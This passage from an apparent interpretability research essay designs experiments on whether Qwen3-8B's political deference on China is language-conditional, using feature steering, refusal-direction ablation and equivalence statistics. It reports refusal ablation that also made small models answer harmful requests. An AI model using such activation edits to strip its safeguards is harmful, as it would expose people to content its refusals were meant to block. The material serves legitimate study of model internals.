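A different experiment on the same model makes this more plausible. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank subtracted a fixed multiple of a political direction, raising the amount in steps from 0 to 50. The answers about Tiananmen went from refusal to evasion and then to factual accounts. At 50, the model's activation along the political direction in a late layer was still positive, at 34 compared with 164 for ordinary sensitive prompts. So the model gave factual answers when the activation was greatly reduced but not reversed, at least in that layer.

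This result depends on how three AI judges classified the answers, and all three agreed on only 76% of the 2,400 answers from Qwen3-8B. Frank treats the distinctions among non-refusals as exploratory.

The English answers became more truthful when the feature found by model diffing was steered negatively. This is also encouraging, but few of those answers are published. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not rate accuracy for this feature, so a fluent but inaccurate account of Pearl Harbor could have scored well.

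The two political directions and the two kinds of arithmetic differ at the same time, so these experiments can't show which difference matters. Four conditions would separate them:

| | Projection at α = 1 | Subtracting a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction from contrasting prompts** | Wrong facts here would support Frank's explanation | Similar to Frank's later experiment |
| **Direction from model diffing** | Not yet tested | Similar to the published negative steering |

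Running all four in English and Chinese would also show whether ablation puts factual knowledge at risk in only one language. A direction might encode the topic for English prompts but only the political signal for Chinese ones. Ablating it would then lower the government-alignment score in both languages, but only the Chinese answers would become franker. The separate score for factual accuracy would reveal the difference.

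### Political refusals in other Qwen3 models

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, reduced political refusals in three Qwen3 models, one with 80 billion parameters and two with 4 billion. Qwen3-8B falls between them in size. They computed a direction that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers, and applied it with negative strength at several layers. They tested the method on 340 prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

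| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Refusals of harmful requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

These effects are large, and the method reduced more than plain refusals, since the definition of refusal includes deflections and state-aligned narratives. But García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, and an answer about the wrong event might well count as compliance.

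The two small models also became much more willing to answer harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal similarly. But Frank found that the political and safety directions in Qwen3-8B were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.06. A test on Qwen3-8B should include harmful requests in each language to see whether an ablation removes political deference or refusal in general.

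The direction isn't specific to China. When García-Ferrero and colleagues added it to the 80B model instead, refusals of questions about politics around the world rose from 25% to as much as 72%. It seems to represent refusing political questions rather than agreeing with the Chinese government.

One of their two formulas comes close to average replacement:

h′ = h − ((h − o) · v)v + αsv

Here v is the direction, s is a scale estimated for each layer, and o is the average activation on prompts at the boundary between refusal and compliance. With α = 0, this formula would set the component along v to its average value at that boundary. The other formula keeps the original component and adds αsv, which is ordinary steering.

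An automatic search chose between the formulas by picking, from the settings that removed enough refusals, the one that changed the model's ordinary answers least. It always picked ordinary steering. This result is narrower than the finding Frank cites the paper for, that political refusal in Qwen3 resists standard ablation. The formula with replacement may have removed just as many refusals but disturbed other answers more. That formula also always included an extra push along v, so the search never compared steering with replacement alone.

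### The missing ablation in Chinese

Frank reports no result from ablating the political direction on Chinese prompts. The Chinese results compare unaltered answers with answers under a control ablation, in four models that don't include Qwen3-8B. The coders found propaganda in 29 of 64 answers in each condition.

Nobody measured the political direction's effect on these prompts, so it can't be compared with the controls' effect. Without that comparison, the identical counts don't support Frank's claim of further confirmation that the effect is specific to the political direction. They could also mean that the control ablation was too weak to change anything. The example prompts in *Refusal Steering* are in English, so that study doesn't provide the missing measurement.

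The first ablation in Chinese will need more questions than Frank's 16. Even if ablation removed all four of Qwen3-8B's refusals and added none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The official-narrative score has much more room to fall, provided the answers stay coherent and on topic.

If ablation changes nothing, the experimenter may simply have removed too little. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank disabled the attention head that seemed to trigger refusals in Phi-4-mini, and the model still refused all 30 test prompts. When Frank disabled 26 heads across several layers, it refused 18. Qwen3-8B's political deference could be similarly spread across features, with the narrower ones for Taiwan and Hong Kong compensating when the broad one is ablated. A stronger test would ablate all of these features together, using the same set in every language.

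## Finding out why an effect appears in only one language

Suppose that steering and ablating the feature both change what Qwen3-8B writes about Tiananmen in English, but neither changes its answers in Chinese. This may be because the dictionary describes Chinese activations badly or because the Chinese scores are already as high as they can go, neither of which has to do with the model's politics. There are five explanations to check before concluding that the model has a separate political tendency in each language.

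### The feature may be inactive on the translated question

If ablating the feature has no effect in Chinese, one explanation would be that the feature is inactive on the Chinese questions. The experimenter should check this by comparing the feature's activation on each English question and on its translation. Inactivity would not explain why steering has no effect in Chinese.

Karne offers a good design for this comparison. The material was 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Each sentence also had a paraphrase and an unrelated partner of similar length. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a meaning. The table shows how often these features were inactive on the same content in another form:

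| Form of the same content | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 22.6% | 34.6% |

Layer 31 is the middle of this model, so it gives the fairest comparison with Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary. At that layer, the features were inactive on more than a fifth of the Serbian sentences. In a later layer, a feature labelled "political leaders" was active on three of the four forms of a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu Jintao, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic form.

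The gap for Chinese in Qwen3-8B may well be smaller, because Qwen3-8B was trained on far more Chinese than Gemma was on Serbian. Karne's selection also favours English and Russian, since every feature had to be active in both.

For the political test, each question needs an English original, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation and a Chinese paraphrase, plus an unrelated political question in each language. The paraphrases show how much the feature's activation varies when the language stays the same. The experimenter should record both the highest activation and the total over the question, because the two languages use different numbers of tokens. Having the model read the same answer in both languages would also help, since the feature might activate only once an answer begins.

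A feature that is active in both languages still may not affect the answers in both. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a close analogue of the whole test, using translation. They looked in Gemma 2 for features that prompt the model to start translating, and varied the languages of the instruction, the source text and the translation. Twenty-two features were consistently active in all four language combinations used for the search. They then doubled each feature or set it to zero, and measured the change in translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

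Only one of the 22 candidate features clearly improved translations when doubled and worsened them when removed. Its effects held up across 23 combinations of six languages. A repeat on Gemma 3 also produced 22 candidates and one clear success. The successful feature stood out less there, because six others also had effects in the expected directions in all four original combinations, though these effects were mostly smaller.

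The successful Gemma 2 feature also shows how easily a comparison between two languages can mislead:

| Instruction | Translation | Change in COMET when the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | English to Chinese | −5.85 |
| Chinese | Chinese to English | −0.49 |
| Chinese | Chinese to Japanese | −3.96 |

The third row shows that the feature matters when the instruction is in Chinese. We might conclude otherwise from the first two rows alone, but they differ in the direction of translation as well as in the language of the instruction. A political test has the same problem if the Chinese questions also differ in wording or topic.

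### The dictionary may have learned an English version of a wider concept

A dictionary can split one concept into several features. If it has one feature for dissidents in English text and another for dissidents in Chinese text, ablating the English feature does not change the Chinese answers, even if the model treats dissidents the same way in both languages.

Some features are tied to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found them by taking a feature's average activation on text in one language and subtracting its average in nine others. Ablating a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but affected the others much less. In some layers, ablating two French features together harmed French more than the sum of the harm from ablating each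 alone. In Chinese, a second feature could likewise act as a backup for the first.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found fewer than five language-specific features per language in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a language's features raised prediction error only in that language, except that ablating the English ones changed almost nothing in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model may mix English with general concepts, so that information about English is spread over many features. If so, a search for language-specific features could miss a political feature that is partly English.

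The layer matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) reports 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by at least 9 of the 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, so the middle layers of Qwen3-8B are a reasonable place to look for a shared political feature, though a somewhat earlier layer might be better. The paper's sparse autoencoders covered the output of one component in each layer instead of the residual stream, so the best layer could differ.

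Most of these features seem to represent the language itself, so they are only weak evidence that a dictionary would split a political concept by language. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) is closer in method, because it trained a crosscoder on three training stages of BLOOM, a multilingual model. It compared the ten features with the most influence on a grammar task in each language. Hindi shared fewer of them than English and French did, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or parentheses. Counting shared features can therefore exaggerate how much two languages have in common.

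#### What an English dictionary misses

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) directly tested how the training text affects dictionaries used to steer which language a model writes in. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it trained one set of dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in many languages, using the same design and 2.1 billion tokens for each set. The multilingual dictionaries did better on every measure of translation and summarisation in Gemma, but the gains were smaller in Llama.

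The proposed explanation is that most entries in an English dictionary represent patterns common in English, so patterns from other languages are weak or missing. This is plausible, but controlling the output language is the task where we would expect multilingual text to help most. The translation feature that Nguyen and colleagues found in Gemma 2 came from a dictionary trained mainly on English, and it worked in all 23 combinations. So an English dictionary can find a feature that works across languages, but we can't rely on it to do so.

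Three checks can show whether the dictionary is the problem:

- **Measure its accuracy in each language.** *Language Defaults Before Content* uses 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the activation and ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction. A dictionary that accounts for 82% of the variance leaves an error roughly 42% as long as the activation, since the square root of 0.18 is about 0.42. That gives a score of about 0.58. A much lower score on Chinese questions than on their English versions would count against the dictionary.
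- **Look for a Chinese counterpart.** The experimenter can search the same dictionary for features that are active on the Chinese questions about China but not on the English ones, then ablate them together with the original feature.
- **Look for the political signal in the error.** A direction computed from official and plain answers in Chinese might lie mostly in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In that case, no feature in this dictionary could remove it.

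### The feature may be active but lead to a different kind of answer

If the feature detects a sensitive topic, the later layers could use that information to produce a refusal in English but make little use of it in Chinese, where Qwen3-8B might produce the official account through a different mechanism.

Frank's *How Alignment Routes* traces part of this process in Qwen3-8B. Layers 15 and 16 form a signal that the topic is sensitive. An attention head at layer 17, called the gate, passes this signal on, and later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen it towards refusal. The strongest amplifiers are at layers 22 and 23.

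The evidence for the gate comes from swapping one head's activation between a sensitive question and a matched harmless one. Frank then measured how improbable the harmless question's continuation was under the model. Over 120 pairs, replacing the gate's activation on the sensitive question with its activation on the harmless one closed 1.13% of the gap between the two questions. The reverse swap produced 0.34% of the gap. These effects are tiny, but none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data produced a combined effect as large. Disabling the gate also weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested.

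The gate is the best candidate found so far, but there may be others, because Frank ran the swap on only ten of the model's 1,152 heads. Components that don't use attention also carry some of the signal.

Models that detect sensitive questions about equally well can still answer them very differently. Frank used a simple classifier on the activations of four models to tell sensitive questions from harmless ones. It was 94% to 99% accurate, even though the models' Chinese answers ranged from mostly propaganda to mostly accurate. This compares models, but two languages within one model could differ in the same way.

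Routing also varies by topic. Qwen3-8B refused all eight of Frank's Tiananmen prompts but only one of the other 112, although most of those were also on sensitive subjects. Comparisons between languages should therefore be made topic by topic, because a different mix of topics in each language could otherwise look like an effect of language.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a dictionary trained at the exact middle would act just after layer 17. Ablating a feature there would be too late to change the gate's input, but could still change the amplifiers' input. If the English answers depended more on the amplifiers and the Chinese answers more on the gate, the ablation would work only in English. Repeating the ablation at layer 15 or 16 would test this.

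To look for a difference in routing, the experimenter can steer the feature by the same amount in both languages and record how the outputs of later attention heads change. If the outputs change in English but not in Chinese, the effect is probably lost in Chinese between the feature and those heads. If they change equally in both languages but only the English answer changes, the effect is lost after those heads.

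Frank's swap could also help, but it needs adapting because an English question and its translation have no matching tokens to swap. The last few tokens of the prompt are a sensible place to try it, since they belong to the chat format and are the same in both languages.

### The score may have no room to move

Qwen3-8B's Chinese answers already scored near the top for official narrative in Frank's tests. The 12 rated answers together fell only two points short of the maximum, so even perfect positive steering could have raised just one or two of them.

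Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, corrects for a similar limit by dividing each change by the room that was left. On a scale from 1 to 5, this gives:

- increase used = (after − before) / (5 − before)
- decrease used = (before − after) / (before − 1)

If steering raised the English average from 3.0 to 3.9, it would use 45% of the available room. In Chinese, a single answer rising from 4 to 5 would use 50%. The correction makes the two languages comparable in principle, but it is far too noisy when the room is as small as it is in Chinese.

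A better solution is to compare questions whose scores before the intervention are near the middle of the scale and similar in both languages. The experimenter should choose the questions using one set of answers and measure their starting scores on another. Otherwise, some questions will qualify only because of an unusually low or high answer, and their scores will move back toward their usual level even without the intervention.

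Probabilities can also show changes that a rating can miss. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, measured how likely models were to say "yes" to pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan, then subtracted one probability from the other, so that a general tendency to say "yes" mostly cancels out. The result runs from −1 (the position of the People's Republic of China) to +1 (the position of Taiwan's government).

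This scale also has limits. When Ko steered one model towards Taiwan's position, its scores on new statements rose by about 0.05, while the same amount of steering the other way lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11. Ko attributes part of the difference to the starting scores, which were already between 0.65 and 0.79.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), spread out the probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 2.4. With log-odds, the experimenter can see whether steering still pushes the model towards an answer it was already very likely to give.

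### The model may respond to the reader it infers

A question in Chinese also suggests where the user lives and which answers they expect. A model could adjust to these clues instead of to the language. Its political tendency would then still be conditional, but on the user's apparent location or expectations.

Chinese script offers a good way to separate these, because software can convert Traditional characters to Simplified ones without changing the words. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggested that the script might signal a user's origin but tested only Traditional characters. Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared both. The table gives the average scores on 16 pairs of statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, on the same scale from −1 to +1:

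| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

Bolt gave "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a 91% probability of "yes" in Simplified characters and 6% in Traditional ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea scored above 0.9 in both scripts, so a general weakness in Simplified Chinese is unlikely. *RegioZH* (2026) also found that converting the script barely changed how well models understood Chinese text overall, although accuracy fell somewhat on material from Hong Kong.

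These results are evidence against treating "Chinese" as a single condition. In Bolt, Traditional Chinese was much closer to English than to Simplified Chinese. However, both models were heavily compressed. The gap between the two scripts was also much smaller on the three pairs about June 1989, at 0.13 for Bolt and 0.10 for Qwen, so the script might matter less for Tiananmen than for Taiwan.

The models may simply continue in the style of the text that a question resembles, so the script effect doesn't prove that they infer anything about the reader. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that those mentioning Taiwan used the mainland government's terms 3.7 times as often when they were in Simplified characters as when they were in Traditional characters. A model could learn this association from such text without representing the user.

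Ko also tried to remove the difference by steering a modified version of Bolt. A direction computed from some statements reliably separated the two scripts on other statements, but adding it changed the scores by at most 0.03 at any strength that left the model working normally. Activations can therefore differ clearly between two conditions even when adding that difference back has almost no effect on the answers.

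Stating the user's location tests more directly whether the effect depends on who the model infers the reader to be. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) separately varied the language of the prompt and the nationality of a persona. On a questionnaire about moral values, changing either one moved a model's answers towards those of people in a given country more readily if the model's developer was from that country. So a Chinese model may be unusually sensitive to both Chinese prompts and Chinese personas.

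A stated nationality may still be a weak signal. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), stating the user's nationality moved 12% to 33% of answers about international conflicts towards the user's country, depending on the model, and 7% to 23% away from it. The net shift was significant in only one model, Qwen3.5-397B. Adding any extra sentence to the prompt may have caused some of the changes.

For the political feature, the experimenter could ask each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, either with no location or with a sentence placing the user in Beijing, Taipei or Nairobi. The Nairobi version is a control that shows the effect of adding a sentence with no obvious connection to the dispute. The experimenter would need to measure the baseline, the feature's activation and the effect of the intervention in each of the 12 conditions.

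If the feature stops affecting English answers when the user is said to be in Beijing, the stated location matters independently of language. If ablation works in Traditional Chinese but not in Simplified, the cause is narrower than the Chinese language. If only the language makes a difference, the effect is less likely to depend on who the model infers the reader is, though a brief sentence about location may not override everything the language suggests about the reader.

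The experimenter also has to check which script the model answers in. The Qwen model replied in Simplified characters to 42 of 81 open questions that Ko asked in Traditional characters.

### Repeating the diff with Chinese text

A feature found in English gets an advantage in English, because the experimenter selected it for its effect there. To give Chinese the same chance, the experimenter can repeat the whole search with Chinese text and choose the feature that most clearly changes answers to the Chinese questions. Applying both features in both languages gives a two-by-two grid:

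| | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature found in English text** | Own language | Transfer |
| **Feature found in Chinese text** | Transfer | Own language |

The new search should use the same two models, layer, dictionary size and amount of text as the original, but the two searches still won't be perfectly comparable. Chinese is not among the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports, according to Andrylie and colleagues, and the slightly older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may also be weak in Chinese. Many of the features exclusive to Qwen3-8B could therefore reflect its better knowledge of Chinese. Replacing Llama with a non-Chinese model that is strong in Chinese would help, but the English search would then need repeating with that model too.

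Automatic labelling could also wrongly mark Chinese features as uninterpretable. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested each label by giving a language model the ten texts that activated the feature most and ten random texts, then asking it to pick out those that matched the label. Features with low scores counted as uninterpretable. A model that is weaker in Chinese could reject an interpretable feature, so a Chinese speaker should check some of the rejected ones.

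#### Own-language results come first

A direction's failure in another language is informative only if the direction works in the language it came from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions transferred well between languages in which models had learned to refuse reliably, whereas Ivanova found that directions from languages with poor safety training had little reliable effect even in those languages.

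If the Chinese feature fails on Chinese questions, we can't tell from its failure in English whether the effect transfers between languages. The Chinese search may have produced a weak feature, or the Chinese answers may depend on something that no single feature controls.

It is fairest to compare two features on the same questions, because the starting scores and the judge are then the same. Comparing one feature across two languages mixes the feature's strength with how easily each language responds to steering. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, for example, directions from Bengali worked well in other languages even where Bengali text responded little to directions from other languages.

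Suppose the English feature lowers the official-narrative score by 1.0 in English and 0.3 in Chinese, while the feature chosen for Chinese lowers the Chinese score by only 0.4. The English feature then achieves three quarters of the Chinese feature's effect in Chinese, so it transfers better than the difference between 1.0 and 0.3 suggests.

The whole grid can then narrow down the explanations, provided "works" means that a feature changes the answers clearly more than its controls do:

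| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both features work in both languages | The languages share a direction, or have two that affect each other's answers |
| Each feature works only in its own language | Each language has its own feature |
| The Chinese feature works in both, the English feature only in English | The English dictionary found a narrow version of a wider concept |
| The English feature works in English, and neither works in Chinese | The problem lies in routing, the score or the Chinese dictionary |

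It is best to use separate grids for steering and ablation. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) provides some evidence for transfer from Chinese under steering. Directions for Chinese social values, learned from Chinese text, raised the models' scores for those values in five other languages. As with any positive steering, this doesn't show that the models normally use those directions in the other languages.

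Training a second English dictionary from a different random seed would show how much two features differ when the language stays the same. If the two English features differ as much as the English and Chinese ones do, language is probably not the reason for the difference.

Comparing directions across languages also requires care, because the wording of the statements can affect whether a model seems to have one direction or two. Ko computed a direction for taking Taiwan's side separately in Traditional and Simplified Chinese. When the statements called the state "Taiwan", the cosine similarity between the two directions was between −0.30 and 0.23 in several middle layers. When most of the statements called it "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the similarity was between 0.66 and 0.82 in about the same layers.

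A third dictionary, trained on equal amounts of English and Chinese, would be useful because it could learn one feature for both languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a similar benefit in Gemma-3, where sentiment directions built from several languages consistently worked better than English-only ones in low-resource languages. The gain might be smaller for Chinese, which has plenty of training text. But if the mixed dictionary produced a feature that worked in both languages where the English dictionary's feature had failed, the original failure would have come from the dictionary rather than the model.

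## Deciding between a stable trait and a conditional behaviour

After working through the five explanations for a one-sided effect, the experimenter decides between a stable trait and a conditional behaviour using three results in each language: whether the tendency appears without intervention, whether steering changes it, and whether ablation weakens it. It is best to decide before collecting data which combinations of results will support each verdict, because almost any pattern can be explained afterwards.

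### Reading the three results together

The table covers English and Chinese, and "works" again means a clearly larger effect than the controls have.

| Tendency with no intervention | Steering works in | Ablation works in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages | Both | Both | Stable trait, as far as these two languages go |
| Both languages | Both, or English only | English only | The feature is language-bound, but the behaviour is not conditional |
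| Both languages | Both | Neither | Consistent behaviour, with no sign that it depends on this feature |
| Chinese only | Both, or Chinese only | Chinese | Conditional behaviour that depends on this feature |
| Chinese only | Both, or English only | Neither | Conditional behaviour, probably with another cause |

Where the tendency appears only in Chinese, ablation has nothing to remove in English, so only the Chinese ablation matters.

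The results are easiest to misread when the tendency appears in both languages but ablation works only in English. Suppose Qwen3-8B gives the official line on Taiwan in both languages, and ablating the feature makes only the English answers franker. The feature's role in producing the deference then depends on language, but the deference itself should not be called conditional, because the unaltered model defers in both languages.

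A developer who tested the ablation only in English might release the altered model as free of the tendency to defer. That model would still defer in Chinese, so the ablation would have created a conditional behaviour that the original model didn't have.

The first column also needs a rule for when a tendency counts as present. A reasonable rule is that questions about China must score higher than matched questions about other countries by more than a preset margin. If the tendency is present in both languages but much stronger in Chinese, the report should give its size in each language, because neither "stable trait" nor "conditional behaviour" fits well.

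An average over topics can hide a conditional behaviour. The models in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* showed no significant overall difference between languages, but they favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Qwen3-8B could likewise have a stable tendency on Taiwan and a conditional one on Tiananmen.

### Testing the difference between two effects

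If separate tests find that the ablation has a significant effect in English but not in Chinese, this does not show that the effects differ, although people often conclude that it does. Suppose the English effect is −0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to −0.1, and the Chinese effect is −0.4, with an interval from −0.9 to 0.1. Only the English effect is significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same size.

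*Interaction effect* (Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues, 2022) describes this mistake in neuroscience, where researchers find a response in one group but not in another and conclude that the groups differ. The mistake is also widespread in biology. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that when studies asked whether a treatment affected males and females differently, only 29% of the analyses it covered tested the difference between the two effects.

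The following example uses invented numbers for 60 questions, each asked in both languages. The scores are average government-alignment scores.

| | Control feature ablated | Political feature ablated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.7 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Chinese | 4.5 | 4.4 | −0.1 |

The test has four steps:

1. For each question, subtract the control score from the political-feature score in each language. This gives an English effect and a Chinese effect.
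2. Subtract the Chinese effect from the English one. The average of the 60 results is −1.1 − (−0.1) = −1.0.
3. Compute how much the results vary between questions. If their standard deviation is 1.7, the standard error of the average is 1.7 / √60, or about 0.22.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval, which runs from −1.43 to −0.57.

The interval excludes zero, so the feature has a larger effect in English on questions like these. A floor effect can't explain the smaller drop in Chinese, because the Chinese score could have fallen by 3.5 points and the English score by only 1.7.

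Comparing the languages question by question can narrow the interval. We would expect the difference between languages to have a standard deviation of 1.7 if each language's effect had a standard deviation of 1.2 and the two effects were unrelated. If the questions that changed most in English also tended to change most in Chinese, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 1.2 and the interval would run from −1.30 to −0.70. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because they add this precision without requiring extra data.

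*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of models that call software tools, reports this kind of comparison for Qwen3.5-9B. In one condition, the intervention had an effect of 59 percentage points when the languages matched and 64 points when they did not. The paired difference was −4.1 points, with a 95% interval from −8.3 to 0.5. The data show no clear sign that the effect depended on language, but they can't exclude a gap of 8 points.

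### Why a non-significant effect may still exist

The Chinese effect in the invented example is −0.1. With a standard deviation of 1.2, its 95% interval runs from −0.40 to 0.20. The effect isn't statistically significant, but it could be more than a third as large as the English one.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had only a non-significant result to support it. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, once the experimenter has set the smallest size that would matter, though no statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero.

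The experimenter first sets a margin, here 0.3 points in either direction, then tests separately whether the data rule out a fall of 0.3 or more and a rise of 0.3 or more. The effect counts as negligible only if both are ruled out. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin.

The 90% interval for the Chinese effect runs from about −0.35 to 0.15. It extends past −0.3, so the test fails. The example therefore supports the claim that the feature matters more in English, but not the claim that it doesn't matter in Chinese.

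With the same average and standard deviation, about 98 questions would narrow the interval enough for the test to pass. But a new set of questions would give a slightly different average. If the true effect were −0.1, a test with 98 questions would pass a little less than half the time, and the experimenter would need about 223 questions for an 80% chance of passing. If the true effect were zero, about 137 would give the same chance.

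Lakens combines the ordinary test with the equivalence test, which gives four possible results for the Chinese ablation:

| Different from zero? | Inside the margin? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The feature has an effect, which may be large enough to matter |
| Yes | Yes | The feature has an effect, but a negligible one |
| No | Yes | Any effect is negligible |
| No | No | Undetermined |

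A difference between languages can be real but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models in the analysis performed equivalently in the two languages, although four showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

In the table of verdicts, "English only" requires the Chinese effect to be negligible. An undetermined effect should be reported as undetermined, not counted as negligible. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for flattery in language models, follows this practice. It set a margin of 4.5 points in advance, confirmed that one effect was negligible, and labelled another "unresolved" because there were too few questions.

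#### Choosing the margin

The margin of 0.3 in the example is arbitrary, and a real test would have to justify it. There are several ways to do so:

- **Variation in the scores.** *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used 0.25 on a five-point scale. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.88, so the margin was stricter than the common rule of half a standard deviation.
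- **Disagreement between raters.** *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7.
- **What people notice.** *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients start to describe themselves as slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale.

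The last approach seems best for political answers. Native speakers could read pairs of answers with different scores and say which is closer to the government's position. The margin would be the smallest difference in score that most of them notice, and it might differ between English and Chinese.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can guarantee a pass. *PRISM* also contains an equivalence test with a margin of 7 points, which a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and it rightly calls that test exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one its data support. In the invented example, that would be just over 0.35 points.

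Even when an equivalence test is passed, the result applies only to the ablation that the experimenter performed. Che and Li removed a refusal direction from a model in two ways. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ablating a feature at one layer could therefore have a negligible effect in Chinese even if a broader ablation would have a large one.

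### What counts as one observation

The calculations above treat each question as one observation, however many times the model answers it. Suppose the experimenter collects ten answers to each of the 60 questions and treats them as 600 observations. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for how much this exaggerates the evidence:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 109 independent ones. Averaging the ten answers to each question before the test avoids treating correlated answers as independent.

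If the 60 questions cover eight topics and the feature affects all questions on a topic, such as Tiananmen, in the same way, the test has closer to eight independent observations than 60. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction for this. With 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Adding topics would therefore help more than adding questions about Tiananmen.

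The intervals also assume that averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against assuming this with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. Those simulations used right-or-wrong answers, so the problem may be milder for differences on a five-point scale, but 60 questions is still a small number. Frank's survey is a good reason for caution, because most of its early differences disappeared with more prompts.

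*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) checks the whole procedure by comparing two independent samples of answers from the same unaltered model, where the true difference is zero. The experimenter could do the same for the political feature in each language. If the two Chinese samples differ by 0.2 on average, an ablation effect of 0.2 in Chinese could be noise. Most of the noise in Kaplan's tests came from the models' own variation rather than from the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

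#### More than two languages

Comparing every pair of six languages takes 15 tests. If the languages didn't really differ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for comparisons between language models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores. A simpler option is to compare each of the other languages only with the discovery language, which leaves five tests, and to use a stricter threshold for each.

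A claim that the feature works in every language needs no stricter threshold, because all the tests must succeed and one lucky result isn't enough. The danger is missing a real effect. If six independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting their effect, the chance that all six succeed is only 26%. Raising that to 80% would require about a 96% chance for each test.

### Which languages "every language" covers

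Nobody will test every language, so any claim that a trait is stable has to rest on a sample. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, borrow three terms from linguistics to make such claims precise. The universe is the set of languages the claim covers, the frame is the set from which the experimenter can choose, and the sample is the set tested. For Qwen3-8B, the universe might be every language in which people use the model. The frame would be smaller, limited to languages in which the model can write coherent answers and the experimenter can find translators and human coders.

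Testing a random sample of languages lets us estimate an upper limit on the share of languages in which the feature fails. If the feature works in all 10 languages drawn at random from a large list, we can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 26% of the languages on that list. With two languages, the limit is 78%. Even that weak limit doesn't apply to tests in English and Chinese, because they are not a random sample.

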